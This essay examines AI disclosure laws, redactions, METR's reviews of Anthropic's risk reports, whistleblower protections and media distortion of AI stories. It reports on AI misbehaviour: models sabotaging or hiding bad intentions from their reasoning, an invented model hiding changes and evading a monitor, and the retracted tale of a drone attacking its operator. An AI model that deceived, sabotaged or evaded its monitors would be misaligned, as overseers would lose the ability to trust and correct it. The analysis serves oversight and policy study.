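Hattingh (2025) argues in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that trade secrets are the biggest weakness in disclosure laws. The legal definition is so broad that even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability might qualify. An honest trade secret claim can also leave the public uninformed. If a company invented a much cheaper way of testing for dangerous abilities, and a competitor could copy it after hearing the basic idea, the company could lawfully redact the whole description of how it tests its models.

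Other trade secret claims will be doubtful. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and until then a company has a strong incentive to assume that it is. Hattingh proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to redact what the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and letting the attorney general contest redactions. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims.

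Hattingh was writing about drafts, but none of the three states adopted either change. This may be hard to fix later because American law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given the government under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after the promise had ended. Hattingh worries that AI companies could similarly cite the redaction clauses as evidence that they were entitled to expect secrecy.

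But the reforms would help less than they appear to, because companies can often avoid redacting anything. SB 53 mostly requires descriptions and summaries, and a company has to justify what it redacts from them but not what it chooses to leave out. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's training data a "proprietary mix", which wasn't a redaction because SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose anything about training data. The law also doesn't require anyone to count redactions, so it won't produce official figures on how companies have used the redaction clause since January 2026. If someone did count them, a low number could mean either that companies had been open or that they had written very short summaries.

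### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too. A company could break the law by hiding a catastrophic risk, or by knowingly exaggerating one to make its model sound impressive, as critics suspected Anthropic of doing with Mythos Preview.

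An exception covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the invented company announces that its new monitor caught 46 of 50 staged attempts, when the true number was 26. If a hidden fault in the test software misled careful staff, the exception would probably protect the company. If the chief executive sincerely believed the figure but had never asked to see the results, the statement might have been in good faith but unreasonable.

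Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the law's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the penalties. The attorney general also has to find out that a statement is false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

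### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July and is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

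The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign give the AI Office much more information than they give the public.

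| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Published July 2025 |
| Public documents | Framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
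| Risks of internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | No separate summary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Protecting safety and security measures, or sensitive commercial information |
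| Must the company explain redactions? | Yes, as far as it safely can | Same | Same | No |
| Who can see the full text? | Nobody named | Nobody named | The auditor | The AI Office |
| How long must the company keep it? | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, and longer for the audit report | 10 years for model documents |
| False statements | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same | Same | No general ban, but the AI Act allows fines for misleading the regulator |
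| Anonymised totals | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly from January 2029 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York has a few advantages over California. Its regulator can share the summaries about internal use with other government bodies and can add publication requirements without a new law. It also tracks incidents better. Both states can let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's rule. New York requires companies that do this to send the state a copy of their reports at the same time, but California might never receive them.

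Illinois goes furthest in checking redactions. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor the full text of everything it has redacted. The company can require the auditor to read the text on company premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor can report that a redaction was unnecessary. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

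The arrangement is flawed because the company chooses the auditor, pays it and redacts its report. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may be reluctant to dispute the company's trade secret claims. Hattingh doubted that auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle such claims.

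According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office documents about their models when it asks, but the code only recommends publishing them. The safety chapter requires some public summaries, though companies can remove commercially sensitive information from them. This arrangement suits people who trust the AI Office to act on what it reads more than citizens who want to judge whether the office is doing its job.

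### When a contract requires secrecy

AI companies' contracts with data licensors and outside evaluators usually contain confidentiality clauses. Andrea Martinez argues in the *American University Business Law Review* that these clauses can conflict with SB 53.

Suppose a laboratory lets the invented company use its private set of biology questions, on condition that the company reveals neither the questions nor the model's score. When the company launches the model, SB 53 requires it to summarise the results of its risk assessments. The redaction clause protects the developer's trade secrets but doesn't mention anyone else's. The company could argue that trade secret law obliges it to protect the laboratory's secrets too, making the redaction necessary "to comply with any federal or state law", but nobody knows how much this would let it remove. The laboratory may sue the company for redacting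 too little, or the state may sue it for redacting too much.

SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a company publishes, so presumably the company can't redact its reports to OES. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but SB 53 only encourages some disclosures, such as incident reports about models below the threshold. A company that volunteered such a report could breach a confidentiality agreement.

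Companies can avoid most of this conflict because the law requires summaries, and a summary such as "the model scored above our danger threshold" reveals very little about the laboratory's questions. Martinez recommends that new contracts explicitly allow the disclosures that SB 53 requires.

Contracts with the federal government are a more serious obstacle. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the NSA tested a model under a contract that forbade the company to discuss the results, the company could have a lawful reason to leave them out of its report. The contract might be secret too, so outsiders couldn't check whether it conflicted with the law. It isn't clear whether an agreement under the White House's unpublished framework would count as such a contract.

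### Federal proposals

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should publish their safety frameworks. The Trump administration has been less supportive of the states' efforts. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a December 2025 executive order threatened the funding of states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Several states retreated, but the order didn't stop California, New York or Illinois.

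In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing these three laws into federal law and barring states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would do something similar. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish frameworks much like California's, including how they manage the risks of internal use. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a company that left out a required section for 90 days could owe $90 million, while California might treat the same omission as a single violation with a penalty of at most $1 million.

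The draft would also reduce disclosure by overriding another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data. It would bar states for three years from passing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, which could rule out new disclosure requirements. That is a long time to freeze rules for internal models, which the public currently learns the least about. Nobody had formally introduced the draft as of December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

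In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described Senate talks on a bill that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model and would override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September, so outsiders couldn't tell what companies or the government would have to disclose about a blocked model. Senator Maria Cantwell has a separate framework. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that any federal law should replace state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

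Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could learn about a model like the one in the example while the company was still using it only internally. How much the public learned would depend on what the law let the evaluators publish.

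## How outsiders check what has been withheld

Evaluators placed inside an AI company could read the parts of a document that the public can't. Someone needs to, because readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a cut was justified or just convenient for the company. Suppose a company publishes its safety team's report with a black bar in a sentence about one of its monitors. The bar might hide the name of a tool that attackers could exploit, or that the monitor caught only 3 of 50 staged attempts. The company could say "removed for security reasons" in either case.

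Information that the company left out of a report entirely is even harder to notice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi presumed that the company hadn't silently omitted the worst from its August 2026 report, and praised the report on that basis. The public version did include some embarrassing admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. But only someone who has seen more than the public can check whether the worst was omitted.

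### What a reviewer sees

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning that the models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The published version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR received the full text of Anthropic's sabotage risk report along with the proposed cuts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the cuts by their scope, by whether the stated reasons were sound, and by whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's. It also considered whether any missing text mattered to its disagreements with the report. This last question is probably the most useful to readers, because the whole conclusion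 can depend on a dull technical detail.

The cuts were small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR agreed that competitors could benefit from this information. It found two sets of details important to its assessment: how much Anthropic had scaled up training for Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR thought Anthropic was right to hide these, but asked it to tell readers what kind of information was missing, and Anthropic did. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact.

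METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. It asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen the answers. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, so this was a weak check.

METR's follow-up questions worked better. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had been wrong about its own model and had not hidden the problem through redaction.

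METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that part of one redacted passage could have been published with little downside. These complaints are minor, but they show that a reviewer can test the reason given for each redaction.

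Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR didn't review whether the report should have included those answers. Some reassured METR, but another disclosed methodological problems in an experiment, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere. A reviewer who comments only on redactions would miss evidence like this.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence wouldn't exist for a model the company never released.

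### The October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

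METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter more here than the agreement itself, because they help readers judge whether later models will be safe too. If a model is safe because the company's safeguards would stop it, the company has some reason to hope that they will stop the next model as well. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the argument gets weaker with every improvement.

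The review also found that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. METR could report this without publishing the examples, which might have helped someone evade the monitoring. But readers still don't know whether the monitoring was slightly weaker or much weaker.

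Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report, so they couldn't easily have found anything that Anthropic had left out of that report too. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such an unflattering review through. Still, published reviews are poor evidence about how a company uses a veto, because the public might never hear about a review the company blocked.

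### When the reviewer can't show the evidence

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced a different arrangement, in which a METR team would get access like an employee's and METR would publish its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the team had six members, who received company hardware and almost the same access as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic couldn't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

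METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its conclusions but not its evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

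METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

In one case, the public can see how the private version of a report differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97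 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence matched the central estimate, but "roughly two" would have told legislators more. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

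Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this problem before the November study. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that outside scientists should be able to interpret the evidence for themselves, trusting only that the evaluator isn't lying. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. The November study fell well short of this standard. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

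The terms have varied a lot between reviews, even with the same company and the same reviewer. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the terms were different again, and Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text (METR, September 2026).

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, written answers, one structured employee interview | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | No changes |
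| Mythos 5.1 tests, September 2026 | Scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit the draft | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public | Redacted most of the most informative evidence |

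METR had the least access in the October review and published its criticism uncut. In November it had much more access but could show readers less of what it had found. This may be hard to avoid, because a reviewer who sees more secret information has more to leave out of its report.

### Are private reviewers good enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

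METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no AI company can easily leave it short of money. But a company can withdraw access, and without access METR can't do most of this work.

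METR's published criticism is evidence that it hasn't been captured. Besides the October review, METR (2026) published a review in May that found Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Social ties could still lead a reviewer to soften criticism or avoid an awkward question, and neither would show in the published text.

A reviewer's assurance that a report's redactions don't matter is weaker evidence when the reviewer is less likely to find and report a problem. As a rough example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the redactions hide something that would change a careful reader's mind. If a reviewer who would find and report such a thing 80% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, says the redactions don't matter, that chance falls to about 5%. If friendship or lack of time means the reviewer would report it only 30% of the time,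 the same assurance lowers the chance only to about 15%.

Reviewers are also scarce. METR alone assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had additional redacted information that was important to its conclusions. That is helpful, but if METR overlooks a type of problem, readers who rely on the report will miss it at all four companies. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

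Adding reviewers creates more places from which secrets can leak. An organisation that holds confidential information from several AI companies is an obvious target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Having reviewers work on the company's own computers is more secure, because sensitive documents don't have to leave the company, but it makes the reviewers more dependent on the company they are reviewing.

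### Government testers, legislators and auditors

Government testers can study things that private reviewers legally can't. For example, METR's staff couldn't normally compare a model's answers with classified facts about nuclear weapons, but Anthropic has worked with the US agency that maintains those weapons to test what Claude knows about them.

The main civilian testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release under voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse them much as it can refuse METR. They don't need a company's money or friendship, but they answer to politicians with other aims. The British department that runs the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 to explore investment and the use of AI in public services. CAISI's job includes supporting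 American industry as well as testing its models.

Government testers can publish some results, but they leave out details that would help attackers and must protect what companies tell them in confidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had much more freedom when it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download the models' weights, but testers depend most on permission for the models the public knows least about.

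Legislators who receive classified briefings have more power but less freedom to speak. Members of Congress don't go through the usual security clearance process, though their staff do. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain why. The public found out in June 2013, when documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.

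A senator who learned in a closed briefing that a model could hack into power stations would likewise have to vote on the problem without being able to tell voters about it. But members of Congress could reveal a company's trade secrets in debate if they thought it necessary, because trade secrets usually aren't classified and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say there. That protection may make companies reluctant to tell them anything.

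A large developer can refuse METR or the government testers, but from 2028 Illinois will require it to undergo a yearly audit. That audit may be narrower than METR's October review, which criticised the quality of Anthropic's evidence. An auditor checking whether a company had followed the law and its own framework might not assess whether the framework was any good.

### Employees as the last check

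All these outsiders depend to some extent on what the company gives them. Employees may know what the company left out, which is why in 2025 METR wanted Anthropic's staff to be able to read the company's answers. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the sabotage report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant breaches of its safety policy.

Employees can help outsiders learn what a company has withheld only if they are free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left without signing. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the agreements.

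The following month, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to let staff discuss their concerns openly, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

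California's SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

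At the invented company, these protections would probably cover the two safety staff who objected to keeping the model in use. They might not cover the employee who found the hidden changes by chance, if he or she was an ordinary engineer. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but a model hiding changes in 3 of 400 runs may not involve either.

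A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who report security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't use contracts to remove these rights. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

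### Reporting and leaking

Whether a report is lawful depends mainly on who receives it and how. Federal law protects someone who gives a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The safety staff could therefore tell the attorney general exactly how the model avoided the monitor, if they suspected that the company had broken SB 53. If they told a newspaper only that the model existed, they could be breaking their contracts, even though that fact is much less dangerous. Classified information has its own channels, such as an agency's inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress. An official who gives it to the press instead can go to prison, whatever it shows.

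People can also disagree about whether something was a leak. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the alleged leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had previously sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said it hadn't dismissed him for raising those concerns. Outsiders can't judge whether sharing the document was a leak without seeing it.

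A confidential report is usually the better choice, because the recipient can ask for more evidence and keep the dangerous parts private. An employee who leaks has to judge alone what is safe to reveal, and can't take back what has been published. But the attorney general might not understand a confidential report, or might do nothing about it, and the employee may never learn which happened. Snowden's leak revealed what Wyden hadn't been able to say for two years, but it also exposed intelligence methods that had little to do with Americans' telephone records.

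## How news coverage and rumour distort what is disclosed

Employees who leak documents usually give them to journalists, and most people read only the headlines, which is also how they learn about companies' official announcements. People can be misinformed even if nobody lies. If the people running a project stay silent, outsiders guess, and their guesses spread as rumours. Once something is disclosed, press officers, reporters, headline writers and social media users may each make it sound a bit more exciting.

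### Why silence produces rumours

Rumours can be true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define them as unverified information that people pass around to make sense of an unclear or threatening situation. In the week after the bombing of Hiroshima, one rumour was that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine mist of petrol. Another was that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles, which was correct.

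In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed what they called the basic law of rumour. As Spiro and Starbird (2023), in *Rumors Have Rules*, explain it, the strength of a rumour is proportional to its importance to the listener multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

rumour ∝ importance × ambiguity.

A vague announcement can cause more rumours than either a clear one or a well-kept secret. Suppose we score importance and ambiguity from 0 to 10 and multiply them to get a score for rumour. While nobody outside the invented company knows about its new model, the importance to outsiders is 0, and so is the rumour score. If the company announces only "a discovery with serious implications", importance and ambiguity might both jump to 9, giving a rumour score of 81. If it explains that the model does most of the company's research, and adds the other facts it can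 safely publish, ambiguity might fall to 3 and the rumour score to 27.

In the early 1990s, General Motors announced that it would close a plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, but did not say when or why. DiFonzo and Bordia report that workers heard rumours that the plant would stay open to build a different car, or that a Japanese company would take it over.

The law looks more scientific than it is. Allport and Postman adapted it from research on how people make predictions, and hadn't tested it on rumours. Importance is also hard to measure. Later researchers mostly kept ambiguity and added other causes, such as distrust of official information, novelty, and the public's ability to think critically.

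The evidence that anxiety also causes rumours to spread is mixed. Pezzo and Beckstead (2006), in *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, studied rumours about a student's death from meningitis and the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. People were much more likely to pass on a rumour if they believed it, while their anxiety about it typically had no overall effect. Oh, Agrawal and Rao (2013), in *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services*, looked at Twitter posts during three crises and compared three causes of rumours. They found that information with no clear source was the most important and anxiety the least.

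An AI company can't make its model less important, but it can make the evidence less ambiguous and put its name to a statement.

Withholding information can start rumours, even when there is a good reason for it. In *Rumors on the Agenda*, Fine, Nord and colleagues (2025) give the example of officials who warn of a higher risk of terrorism but won't say why. A few police cars outside a shopping centre can then start a rumour of an attack. But the researchers also think rumours have multiplied online because people have too much information and can't find the reliable part. If so, a company that answers the public's main question deep in a long system card may not prevent many more rumours than one that doesn't answer it.

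### Exaggeration that starts in the press office

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated news. Health research is a good place to check whether they are right, because researchers can compare the original paper, the press release and the news story.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared research papers with 462 press releases that leading British universities issued about them in 2011, and with 668 news stories about the same research. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper. For example, writing that wine causes cancer would be an exaggeration if the researchers found only that people who drink wine get more cancer.

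Among the relevant press releases, 40% exaggerated advice to readers, 33% exaggerated claims about cause and effect, and 36% exaggerated what studies of animals or cells showed about people. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate if the press release had done so.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated in each study:

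| Type of claim | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, other releases | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| From animals to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The other two results held up well, but the result for advice didn't. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggeration may explain this, since it counted a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration if the warning wasn't in the paper.

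Press officers may exaggerate because they expect more coverage. Neither British study found a significant difference in coverage, but a Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get into the news, so exaggeration may increase coverage.

Secrecy may have caused some of the exaggeration. The share of press releases that exaggerated what animal studies showed about people fell from 36% to 21% between the two British studies. Bratton and colleagues suggest that universities had sometimes described animal research as if it were about people to hide their animal laboratories. Most of these universities had since joined agreements to be open about animal research, so they had less reason to hide it.

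These studies can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because an exciting result might tempt both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019) therefore ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect for others, both for a third group, and neither for the rest.

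News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the press release's claims, and 52% otherwise. The stories' main claims matched it 62% and 60% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The effects were small partly because many releases were already careful. The researchers found something to correct in only 59 of the 144 releases they had set out to correct, and press officers accepted the correction for 35.

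When Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they actually contained, the difference in headlines was much bigger (60% against 32%). About a fifth of news stories included a caveat about cause and effect when the release had one, and almost none did otherwise. This comparison wasn't randomised, so it may exaggerate the benefit. Neither analysis found that careful releases got less coverage.

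### What AI coverage is like

AI news has often depended on companies for its subjects and sources. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study that found nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

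More recent studies have found more cautious coverage. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022. The articles were generally cautious, but were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. The title of Corvinus University of Budapest's press release about the study, *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), is a small example of exaggeration, because counting what newspapers wrote can't show how much they shaped AI's future.

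*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to analyse 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But the share was higher still, at about 41%, among North American articles that weren't mainly about AI. North American newspapers may therefore cover AI negatively because they cover most subjects that way.

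North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to contain a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to five points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was. This adjustment may go too far, because an article about a real danger will be negative. The comparison with other news is more convincing.

All this research measures the tone of articles, which doesn't show whether they are accurate. Finding out how a particular story went wrong requires tracing it back to its source.

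### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a paper on chatbots that learned to negotiate. They rewarded the chatbots for good deals but not for proper English, so some drifted into a repetitive shorthand. Because the researchers wanted chatbots that could talk to people, they changed the training to keep the chatbots using English.

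The Inquirer's early report, *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017), was fairly calm. About six weeks later, much more dramatic versions went viral. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected some of the headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The bots had used odd language, but the engineers had not panicked or narrowly prevented a disaster.

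Several sources corrected the claim that Facebook had shut down its chatbots out of panic. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, explained the decision to a magazine, The Independent added a note in brackets that nobody had panicked, and fact-checkers looked into the story. But four years later the claim was still common enough for Misbar to publish another fact-check, *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021).

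The false story spread even though anyone could already have read the paper, so openness did not prevent misreporting in this case. It did make it easy to show that the story was wrong.

### The "rogue drone", 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater), described his example of a drone ordered to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, with a human operator who had the final say on each attack. According to the report, as quoted by Willison (2023), "one simulated test saw" the drone decide that the operator was getting in the way and attack the operator.

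There had been no such test. The Air Force denied the story, and on 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted to misspeaking, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The example was a thought experiment from outside the military, though Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible.

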